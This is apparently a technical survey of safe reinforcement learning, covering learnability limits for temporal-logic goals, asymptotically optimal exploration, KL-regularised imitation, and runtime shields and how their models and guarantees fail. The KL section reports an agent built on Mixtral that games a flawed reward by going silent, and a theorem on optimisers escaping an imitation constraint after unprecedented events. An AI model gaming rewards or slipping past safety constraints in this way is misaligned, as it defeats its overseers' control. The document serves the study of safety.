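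The drawback is that accumulated reward is continuous and has no natural limits, so a program needs a grid that suits the particular problem. The risk level was attractive because it always lies between 0 and 1. The solution also applies only to the initial α for which the program computed it.

Recent work tries to control the error from the grid. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) computes values on a grid and then optimises over z in an outer step. For MDPs in which no reward is positive, it proves that

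$$\Psi^*-\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}\ \le\ \Psi\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{computed policy})\ \le\ \Psi^* ,$$

where Ψ is the computed value, Ψ\* the true optimum and Δ an error term for the grid. The computed value can be too low, but the policy always delivers at least that much, whereas the method of 2015 could promise 100 and deliver 0. The division by α makes the bound weakest for the most cautious planners. For the same Δ, the permitted error at α = 0.05 is ten times as large as at α = 0.5.

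## Proving that a whole class of methods cannot give the guarantee

After Hau and colleagues refuted the risk-level decomposition for CVaR, planners could still switch to methods that track the accumulated reward. An impossibility theorem shows that no method in the class it covers can give a particular guarantee. The usual proof needs two environments that look alike to the learner but require opposite actions. The calm and stormy worlds in the drone example were such a pair only because all the data came from a drone that never tried the short route. Such a pair is harder to construct when the learner can run any test. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most LTL formulas, even a learner with this freedom cannot give the guarantee that theorists usually ask for.

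### Two environments and one rare transition

In both environments, the agent starts in a state s₀ and has two actions, a₁ and a₂. Either action leaves it in s₀ with probability 1 − p and moves it with probability p to h or q, two states it can never leave. In the first environment, a₁ leads to h and a₂ to q, and the second environment swaps these destinations. The agent's task is to reach h eventually.

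An agent that always chooses the right action succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, because there is no time limit. Always choosing the wrong action guarantees failure. Under any policy, the agent eventually leaves s₀, at a time that does not depend on its actions, and the action it chooses at that moment leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. The policy's success probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so if ε is below 1/2, no policy can be within ε of the optimum in both.

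Yang and colleagues judge learning algorithms by the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. For every ε and δ, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The designer chooses or knows all of these quantities, and so can work out in advance how long to train. The bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the designer doesn't know them.

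The theorem also assumes the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. An agent that must move from state to state has no more access to the environment than this, so the theorem applies to ordinary reinforcement learning too.

Now suppose that none of the N samples shows the agent leaving s₀. Such a record is equally likely in both environments, so the learner responds to it in the same way in both. Whatever policy it returns is good in at most one of them. In at least one environment, the learner therefore fails in at least half of these uninformative cases. Their total probability is at least (1 − p)^N, so its failure probability in that environment is at least

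$$\tfrac12\,(1-p)^N .$$

With N = 10,000 and p = 0.00005, (1 − p)^N is 0.607. If the learner spends all its samples on s₀, it sees no revealing transition in about 61% of runs, and if it spends some of them elsewhere, it sees even less. So in one of the two environments it returns a bad policy in at least 30% of all runs. To keep the failure probability below δ = 0.05 it would need

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)} \ \approx\ 46{,}051$$

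samples, and if p is a thousand times smaller, 46 million. Since p can be as small as one likes, no N fixed in advance is enough, whether polynomial or not.

Rare transitions do much less harm when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching h, the right action in this example has a value of only 0.005, so a learner that picks the wrong one loses at most that much. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, explain that PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards because a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small error in the value. For "eventually reach h", the same small error can change the probability of success from 1 to 0.

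### Every formula without a deadline

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a number H such that the first H labels of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. The formula "a holds now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2, but "always avoid b", "eventually reach h" and "g infinitely often" are not.

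To extend the argument from "eventually reach h" to every other formula without a deadline, the proof uses an infinite sequence of labels made up of a beginning and a block that repeats forever. The sequence satisfies the formula, but switching to a fixed continuation after any number of repetitions would violate it (or the other way round). For "always avoid b", the sequence can be an endless run without b, since b could come at any time. For "g infinitely often", it can be an endless run of g, since the agent could move at any time to a region without g and stay there.

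The labels in the two environments come from the sequence. For "g infinitely often", s₀ and h get the label g, and q gets none. The agent leaves s₀ with probability 1, so it satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches h, and the same lower bound on N applies. If the repeating block has several labels, a loop of several states replaces s₀.

The remaining step is to show that every non-finitary formula has such a sequence. The proof translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. If no accepting loop of the automaton leads to a rejecting one, a run satisfies the formula as soon as it enters an accepting loop, so finitely many steps confirm any success. If no rejecting loop leads to an accepting one, finitely many steps confirm any failure. A formula that meets both conditions is finitary. If a formula is not finitary, its automaton must therefore have a loop that leads to one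 of the opposite kind, and repeating the first loop forever produces the sequence.

Alur and colleagues proved a similar but weaker theorem at the same time, showing that at least one safety formula is not PAC-learnable. Yang and colleagues give a pair of environments for each formula separately, which lets them determine exactly which formulas are PAC-learnable.

For formulas on the learnable side of that boundary, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the automaton reaches its accepting state within H steps, and an existing PAC algorithm for fixed-length tasks can learn from that reward. A designer could therefore replace "always avoid b" with "avoid b for the next 1,000 steps". Suppose q has the label b and p is 0.00005. The wrong action then violates the new formula in only 4.9% of runs, so an agent meets the guarantee with ε = 0.05 without learning anything. Over 100,000 steps, the same action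 leads to b in 99.3% of runs.

### Fifteen algorithms on the same pair

Yang and colleagues also tested fifteen methods on one of these environments, combining five existing ways of turning a formula into a reward, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, with three standard learning algorithms. They set ε to 0.1, varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and N from 10 to 100,000, and repeated each setting until their estimate of the probability of a near-optimal policy had a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

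For each p, this probability rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as N grew, and the rise came later for smaller p. Results were similar for a grid world with traps. Yang and colleagues say the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grows exponentially as p falls, but the theorem only implies growth in proportion to 1/p. For δ = 0.1, the theorem's minimum is 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001.

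The proof already covers all algorithms, so testing fifteen of them does not strengthen it. The experiment does show that the effect also occurs at probabilities that are not extremely small, and that an engineer who doesn't know p cannot tell which curve applies.

### The assumption that has to be added

A working method has to drop at least one condition of an impossibility theorem. The proof above needs a formula without a deadline, a guarantee for every ε, and an environment the designer knows nothing about. Yang and colleagues sort earlier work by the condition it drops. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) runs for a set time and reports whatever ε it has reached, which may be 1, a vacuous bound. The discounted rewards from the section on temporal logic replace the formula but agree with it only for parameter values that depend on p. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) require the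 designer to declare the smallest transition probability.

Other lower bounds can be read in the same way. For ordinary rewards over H steps, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a classical result that for some sets of candidate policies, a PAC learner needs a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ |S|A\}}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where A is the number of actions and |Π| the number of candidate policies. A robot that sees camera images has far too many states for the third term to help. With two actions and 50 steps, the first term is about 10¹⁵. Such a robot needs a small set of candidate policies or some known structure in its environment.

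Perez and colleagues assume the designer also knows one number, the ε-recurrence time T. This is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has made at least two visits to every state of some region it will never leave. T must be large enough for this to hold under every policy that picks a fixed action in each state. By then the agent's finite record shows how it will behave forever. In the pair of environments above, with p = 0.00005 and ε = 0.05, T is about 59,900, because the agent needs that many steps to have left s₀ in 95% of runs. Its average wait there is 20,000 steps.

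Their algorithm, ω-PAC, keeps a count for each state-action pair. It treats every pair with fewer than k samples as if it led straight to success, which draws the agent towards unexplored parts of the environment. It computes the best policy in this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, updates the counts and starts again. It stops once the policy can reach only well-sampled pairs within T steps. With

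$$k = \frac{|S|^2T^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta} ,$$

the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities, so the method meets the PAC standard once T is on the list.

The bound is very conservative. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid world in which the agent has to visit two cells repeatedly and avoid a trap. Together with the automaton, the task has 12 states, four actions and T = 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires 71 million samples for each state-action pair but still allows a shortfall of 0.3 in the success probability. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they saw it return was optimal. On a second task, a chain of eight states, much smaller values of k were usually enough. In the pair of environments with p = 0.00005, the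 formula requires about 35 trillion samples per pair (for ε = δ = 0.05), compared with the minimum of 46,051 from the 2021 theorem.

The designer still has to know T. Perez and colleagues offer a bound for someone who knows only the smallest positive transition probability, $p_{\min}$:

$$T \ \le\ 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)} .$$

The bound on T assumes the worst case, in which the agent has to pass through all the states in a row and every step has probability $p_{\min}$. For the grid world, where $p_{\min}$ is 0.2, the bound is about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ instead of 19. Since k grows with the square of T, using this bound would multiply the required samples by about 10¹⁸.

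*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* lists other parameters on which PAC guarantees for LTL have relied, such as mixing times and expected distances. Designers typically know none of these, so the paper aims only for optimality in the limit and gives no guarantee about the number of samples.

### Exploring until something breaks

There is also a negative theorem about optimality in the limit for agents that cannot start again after a mistake. Yang and colleagues let their learner return to the initial state at any time. Much other work assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped both assumptions and studied an agent with a single, endless run.

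An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value with probability 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Both values are measured from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better there. The requirement is therefore weaker than it sounds, which makes the negative theorem stronger.

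The theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", which is that the agent cannot receive close to the maximum reward at every step forever. Under this assumption, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means roughly that from some point on, no recognisable situation gives the agent a fixed chance of bringing the event about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", to use the paper's term.

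The proof again pairs two environments. Suppose a drone flies through the gap between the buildings every day, and each flight destroys it with probability 0.05. After 50 flights, the drone stops using the short route permanently. Now imagine a twin environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st flight through the gap, after which the drone gets the maximum reward forever. Everything the drone has seen also fits the twin, so it gives up after 50 flights there too. It never makes the one further flight that would bring it the maximum reward. Its value stays below the optimum by a fixed amount, because by "No Heaven" its actual rewards are not close to the maximum. The drone is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the twin, which is a computable environment.

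The same argument works for any number of flights, so an asymptotically optimal drone has to fly through the gap infinitely many times. Its chance of surviving 100 flights is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that are optimal only on average over time. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the three asymptotically optimal agents they consider most interesting, explore this way whether or not "No Heaven" is true.

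One can object that the twin is absurd, since no engineer needs a drone that would do well in a world where the 51st flight leads to paradise. The theorem does not apply to someone who rules out such worlds beforehand. Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for a dangerous environment. They illustrate the alternative with a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability. One action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 0 until some unknown time, possibly forever, and 1 from then on. With their prior and γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It is not asymptotically optimal, because the second action might start giving a reward of 1 at step 200.

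The word "incapacitated" also suggests more than the theorem proves. A drone behind a strong net counts as incapacitated because it can no longer destroy itself, but most people would call it protected. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event, including welcome ones. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the probability of destruction during a finite service life could be small.

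The paper proposes a replacement agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, its value is at least the mentor's, and the probability of handing over control tends to zero. The added assumptions are that the mentor is safe and that Mentee's prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. Even then, only the exploration is safe, because Mentee may still enter a trap it has misjudged when it acts on its own beliefs.

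Cohen and colleagues compared an approximate version of Mentee with Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid, averaging over 20 simulations. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and about one cell in five was a trap that gave a penalty of 30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random except to avoid them. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and did better than both the mentor and the other three agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favors Mentee, because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

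### Staying close to an imitation

A mentor has to be available whenever needed. Developers of language models use a more practical substitute: they train a model to imitate people, then let reinforcement learning change its behaviour only slightly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how much safety this provides if the reward is flawed, so that the highest-reward policies are bad.

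The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} .$$

The divergence is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. If the new policy π always does something that the base policy β does one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If β never does it, the divergence is infinite. If β were a perfect copy of a trusted policy, any finite limit on the divergence would therefore exclude everything the trusted policy never does.

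Suppose a policy β is trained to imitate a trusted policy τ by minimizing KL(τ‖β). If τ never takes a certain dangerous action and β takes it 1% of the time, KL(τ‖β) can still be as low as about 0.01. A new policy identical to β then has zero divergence from β but infinite divergence from τ. So even if the trusted policy and the new policy both have a small divergence from the imitation, the new policy's divergence from the trusted one can be arbitrarily large.

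The main theorem makes this worse. Its imitator is an ideal Bayesian one that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives a model less weight the longer its program is. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once it happens, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible value whose divergence from the imitator, over the agent's whole remaining life, is at most a constant multiple of

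$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big) .$$

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given object. U is the reward objective, v is the value to be reached, and ξ(x) is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers a search procedure and a few standard steps.

The proof starts with any model of the demonstrator that fits the data and constructs a second model that behaves the same way until E happens, then pursues the reward. The second model's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. Both models fit every record equally well, because E has never happened. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator has to assign about one part in a million of its weight to demonstrators who pursue the reward after E, even if the real demonstrators would never do so. The optimiser incurs a penalty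 once, for switching to their behaviour, and almost no further penalty for continuing it.

Δ depends neither on the length of the agent's life nor directly on the amount of training data. More data only makes simple unprecedented events rarer, and does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Switching to total variation distance would not help, because the only actions that would become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

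They acknowledge that nobody can run this ideal imitator, so they tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a student in a conversation, and the agent, which started from the same model, played the teacher. Another program rated how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

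The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few empty replies, after which the base model itself continued the pattern. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also learned to leave out blank lines, which made room for more replies. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower.

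A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent like this, so the agent had probably moved further from the people in the training data than from the model that imitates them. This is a guess, since nobody counted how often real teachers stay silent. The experiment is also small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. It confirms that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern within a small budget, but not that high-reward policies are simple in general, because silence would be simple under any reward.

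Positive results exist for narrower settings. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves guarantees for imitation and KL regularisation in finite MDPs and MDPs with a linear structure. Its assumptions include a minimum probability, to keep KL divergences bounded, and a set of candidate policies that contains a smoothed version of the expert's policy. The smoothed policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so this approach cannot express that the expert would never take a particular action.

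Cohen and colleagues propose a repair that keeps "never" but changes the imitator. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose one plausible demonstrator sends a message half the time and otherwise waits, while another always waits. The imitator then gives "send" a probability of 0 and "wait" 0.5, and with the remaining probability of 0.5, it asks a human for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the demonstrator is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. The probability of asking for help tends to zero over time.

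Nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator, even approximately. The guarantee also depends on a threshold α for counting a model as plausible. To keep the true demonstrator among the plausible models with probability 1 − δ, α has to be smaller than δ times the demonstrator's prior weight, and the designer does not know that weight. A very small α is safe, but it makes more models count as plausible, and the more they disagree, the more often the agent has to ask for help.

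## Testing a runtime shield against errors in its model

The lower bound by Yang and colleagues applies to a learner that knows nothing about its environment beforehand. A shield avoids this bound by making the strong assumption that the designer can supply a model of the environment. To refute the shield's guarantee, a critic looks for an environment that differs from the model in a way that affects safety.

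### How to compute a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that follows the usual steps.

1. The designer writes down an MDP with only those features that matter for safety. For a delivery drone, the position matters but the temperature does not.
2. The designer chooses a specification, such as "reach no unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold, such as 0.05.
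3. For every state-action pair, the program computes the risk

$$\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\;m_{h-1}(s') ,$$

where $m_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest probability, under any policy, of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within the remaining h − 1 steps.

4. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds the threshold.
5. While the agent runs, a translation function turns each observation into a state of the model. A pre-shield then gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and a post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces a blocked action with an allowed one.

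Suppose the drone can fly from its depot into an alley, and the only way out is through the windy gap, which has a 5% chance of a crash. Flying into the alley is harmless in itself but has a risk of 0.05, because even the safest policy must then pass through the gap. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield blocks this move at the depot, where the drone can still choose another action.

A designer who accepts no risk doesn't need probabilities. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, the program then treats the environment as an opponent. It marks the unsafe states, then marks every state from which the opponent can force the agent into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent inside it.

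### What the guarantee requires

An agent that starts in the winning region under such an absolute shield never reaches an unsafe state, however badly it has learned. For this guarantee to hold, the model must contain every transition that can occur in the real environment, and the shield must always have the agent's correct state. A single missing transition or incorrect state invalidates the proof.

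A shield with a threshold above zero guarantees only that, after each allowed action, the agent has some continuation with a risk below the threshold. The agent doesn't have to follow that continuation. The guarantee also requires the probabilities in the model to be right.

### Fifty trials without a slip

In a hypothetical example, a robot can cross a wet bridge, with a 0.02 probability of slipping into the water on each crossing. Its designers accept a risk of at most 0.01 per crossing, so a shield with the correct model would block the robot from crossing. The designers don't know the slip probability, so they estimate it from 50 trial crossings.

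The probability that the robot does not slip in any of the 50 trials is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%. The observed frequency is then 0, which is below the threshold, so the shield allows the crossing. (With a single slip, the frequency would have been 0.02 and the shield would have blocked the crossing.) More than a third of teams running these trials would therefore end up with an unsafe shield, even though the program computed it correctly. Over 100 crossings, their robot would slip at least once with probability 87%.

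An upper confidence bound avoids this. It is the largest slip probability u for which 50 clean trials would still have at least a 5% chance:

$$(1-u)^{50}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u = 1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058 .$$

A shield that uses a slip probability of 5.8% instead of 0 blocks the crossing. To certify with 95% confidence that this probability is at most 1%, the designers need n trials without a slip, where 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ 298.1, so they need 299 trials. The real robot would get through 299 trials without slipping only 0.24% of the time.

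The bound also delays acceptable actions. A crossing with a slip probability of 0.005 is acceptable, but it produces 299 trials without a slip only 22% of the time. Otherwise, the designers have to collect more data before the shield can allow the crossing.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The method estimates an interval for each transition probability and computes the risk of each action using the worst probabilities the intervals allow. The intervals are two-sided, so 50 clean trials give an upper end of 7.1% instead of 5.8%. The intervals also all have to be correct at once, so the permitted 5% chance of error has to cover every transition in the model. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, certifying a risk of 1% for one of them takes 1,055 clean trials.

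The experiments compared four shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. The first shield knew the true probabilities and the second used observed frequencies. The other two used intervals for the probabilities, and one of them also knew which transitions were possible. All but the first shield had between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. With small and moderate samples, the frequency-based shield often missed the required level of safety, even where its agent earned high rewards. The interval-based shields met that level, but their agents earned lower rewards when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could satisfy the specification. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation probability of up to 18%, so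 the main support for the method is its theorem.

### Transitions missing from the model

If the designer of the bridge model assumed dry weather and left out slipping, an absolute shield would allow the crossing, because no transition in the model leads from the bridge into the water.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove how much of the model has to be right. If the specification only requires the agent to avoid certain states, the model must contain every transition of the real environment. It may contain others too, which can only make the shield stricter, and the probabilities can be entirely wrong. (One sentence in the paper states this condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is correct.)

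If the agent also has to reach a goal, the model must have exactly the same possible transitions as the real environment. Suppose a door sometimes opens in the model but is stuck shut in reality. The shield may let the agent into a room whose only exit is that door, because in the model the agent eventually gets out, but in reality it would stay there forever and never reach its goal.

Data cannot show that a transition is impossible, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out about their own method. The usual workaround is again to assume that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − $p_{\min}$, any other outcome would have a probability below $p_{\min}$, so it is ruled out.

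With $p_{\min}$ = 0.01 and a 95% interval for a single action, this takes 368 trials without a slip. If the true slip probability is 0.001, the declaration is false, and there is a 69% chance that 368 trials include no slip. In that case, the program removes slipping from the model, and the shield treats the crossing as risk-free. Over 1,000 crossings, the robot has a 63% chance of falling in at least once. The method in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which builds a shield from a fixed data set, also assigns an exact probability of 0 to transitions it treats as impossible. Its intervals account for errors in the probabilities, but not for errors about which transitions are possible.

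### Hidden states and late observations

Carr and colleagues mention that switching on a light is safe in most situations, but not when there may be a gas leak. If the robot can't smell gas, a model built only from its camera images represents a normal room and a room with a gas leak as the same state. A shield computed from experience in normal rooms then allows the robot to switch on the light in both.

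Their shield keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations, and allows an action only if it is safe in every state on the list. In an unfamiliar room, the list contains both "normal" and "leaking", so the shield blocks the switch until an observation rules out a leak. Ruling out a leak again depends on the model. If the model contains a gas alarm that always works but the real alarm is broken, the shield removes "leaking" from the list when the alarm stays silent, and allows the switch.

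Carr and colleagues also gave agents the list as an additional input without blocking any actions. These agents still made unsafe choices while learning, so the information alone did not replace the shield. This error can also enter through the translation function in TempestPy. If a programmer swaps two coordinates, the shield looks up the allowed actions for the wrong state, even though the table is correct.

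A late observation has a similar effect. Suppose a robot moves along squares 0 to 4, with a cliff at square 5. At each step it goes forward one square or stops. A shield that knows the current position blocks "forward" on square 4. If the position report arrives one step late, a robot that has just moved onto square 4 appears to be on square 3, so the shield allows "forward" and the robot goes over the cliff.

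The designer can repair this by including the last action in the state. A report of "square 3" followed by the action "forward" means the robot is now on square 4. If the wheels sometimes spin without moving the robot, it could be on square 3 or 4, and the shield has to block "forward" because moving forward is unsafe from one of them. The repair requires an upper limit on the delay. If the designer allows for one step and the real delay is sometimes two, the shield's estimate of the robot's position can still be one square behind.

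### States with no safe action left

Some simpler safety systems simulate the next few steps instead of computing a winning region. They let an untrusted controller act as long as the simulation shows no violation, and otherwise hand over to a backup controller. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state example in which this rule fails. From q₀, the backup controller stays in q₀ and the untrusted controller moves to q₁. From q₁, both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A one-step simulation from q₀ ends in q₁, which is not itself unsafe, so the rule allows the move even though it makes a violation unavoidable.

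Looking further ahead does not solve the problem, because the counterexample can always be extended with more states between q₁ and the unsafe state. The rule becomes safe if it allows only moves into states from which the backup controller stays safe forever, but this can be too strict. If the untrusted controller leads from q₁ back to q₀, it could run forever without harm, yet the stricter rule never lets it leave q₀, because the backup controller would fail in q₁.

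Miller and colleagues propose learning when to switch instead. They give unsafe states a penalty so large that no optimal policy enters one. For a deterministic system with n states, a penalty of

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

is enough, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step. In their experiments with simulated vehicles and aircraft, they replaced n with the maximum length of an episode. For 400 steps and γ = 0.995, this gives a penalty of about 1,485 times the largest reward. The learned switches stayed safe in every scenario they tested, while the simulation-based rules sometimes failed. But the theorem is about exactly optimal policies. A trained neural network comes without a proof that it is optimal, and they selected theirs from the networks that had been safe in evaluation.

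Even if its model is perfect, a shield with a threshold can also let an agent reach a state with no safe action. Suppose an action puts a robot on a narrow ledge with probability 0.1, and even the safest action there makes it fall half the time. The risk of the first action is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. On the ledge, the risk of every action exceeds the threshold. TempestPy's pre-shield then allows only the least dangerous actions. Other designs use a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, but neither approach brings the risk back under the threshold.

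### Small risks that add up

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains a counterexample to the kind of shield it presents. An agent makes four moves, each time choosing between action A, which is always safe, and action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 10%. The specification limits the total probability of reaching a bad state to 10%. The shield allows B at every step because the agent could take A from then on, which would keep the risk at 10%. But an agent that takes B all four times reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. With a limit of 1% and 100 steps, the same mistake gives a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

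The article presents this as a deliberate choice. A shield could instead record the risks the agent has already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Because a memoryless shield keeps no such record, its threshold does not limit the risk over the whole mission.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield, even with memory and a perfect model, can always enforce a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state without ever interfering with a safe policy. In the counterexample, the limit is 0.5 and a fair coin sends the agent to s₁ or s₂. Each state offers a safe action and a bad action that certainly leads to a bad state. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the two states is within the limit. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must therefore allow the bad action in both states,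 so it also allows a policy that takes the bad action in both and certainly fails.

The shield observes only the branch that occurred, so in s₁ it has no information about what the agent would have done in s₂. Heck and colleagues define a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other branches. It keeps the agent within the overall limit, but in the coin example it has to block both bad actions, and in their experiments it allowed no more than an absolute shield. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour elsewhere and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it can't guarantee the limit. A third kind allows one of the two safe policies and rules out the other. Heck and colleagues can construct such shields step by step from recorded histories, although a permissive one may need a very large record.

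The impossibility theorem covers only shields that see nothing beyond the agent's history and proposed actions. It doesn't cover the robust shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which also requires the agent to declare how much risk it may take from each possible next state. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation, which is 0.5 in the coin example. Before each move, it assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these may not exceed its current budget. It can assign 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, or the reverse, so it can choose either safe policy, but it cannot assign 1 to both.

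### Learning the model while the shield is running

The robust shield needs a simulator, or some other safe source of data, before the agent starts. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has no such source. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The agent learns under a shield, and after every 1,000 episodes a program estimates new probability intervals from the agent's experience and computes a new shield. The standard version assumes the worst probabilities in the intervals, looks 100 steps ahead and uses a 5% threshold.

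A cautious initial shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show that a blocked action is safe. The agent therefore takes a random action on 5% of its steps, which may be one the shield blocks. In two of the five environments, agents that could never take blocked actions missed routes with higher rewards. But allowing these actions means that the shield does not guarantee safety during training.

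The standard intervals also have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Brorholt and colleagues tested intervals that do, based on Hoeffding's inequality, but these sometimes remained too wide to be useful. The inequality is especially inefficient for rare events. Using it to show that the slip probability is at most 1%, with a two-sided 95% interval, takes about 18,445 trials without a slip, compared with 368 for the exact interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use.

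Brorholt and colleagues repeated each of their 21 configurations 100 times. In an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policies were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and about 4% with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft task, however, the shielded agents' final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The shield there was mostly in its emergency mode because no action satisfied the threshold. Frequently visited states had narrower intervals and so looked safer than unexplored ones, which kept the agent on a mediocre route. Updating the shield more often made this worse. With an update every 250 episodes, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% for an update every 2,000.

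The length of the lookahead mattered most in the gravity environment and in "crossroads", where the agent chooses one of two roads and then follows it for 100 steps.

| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
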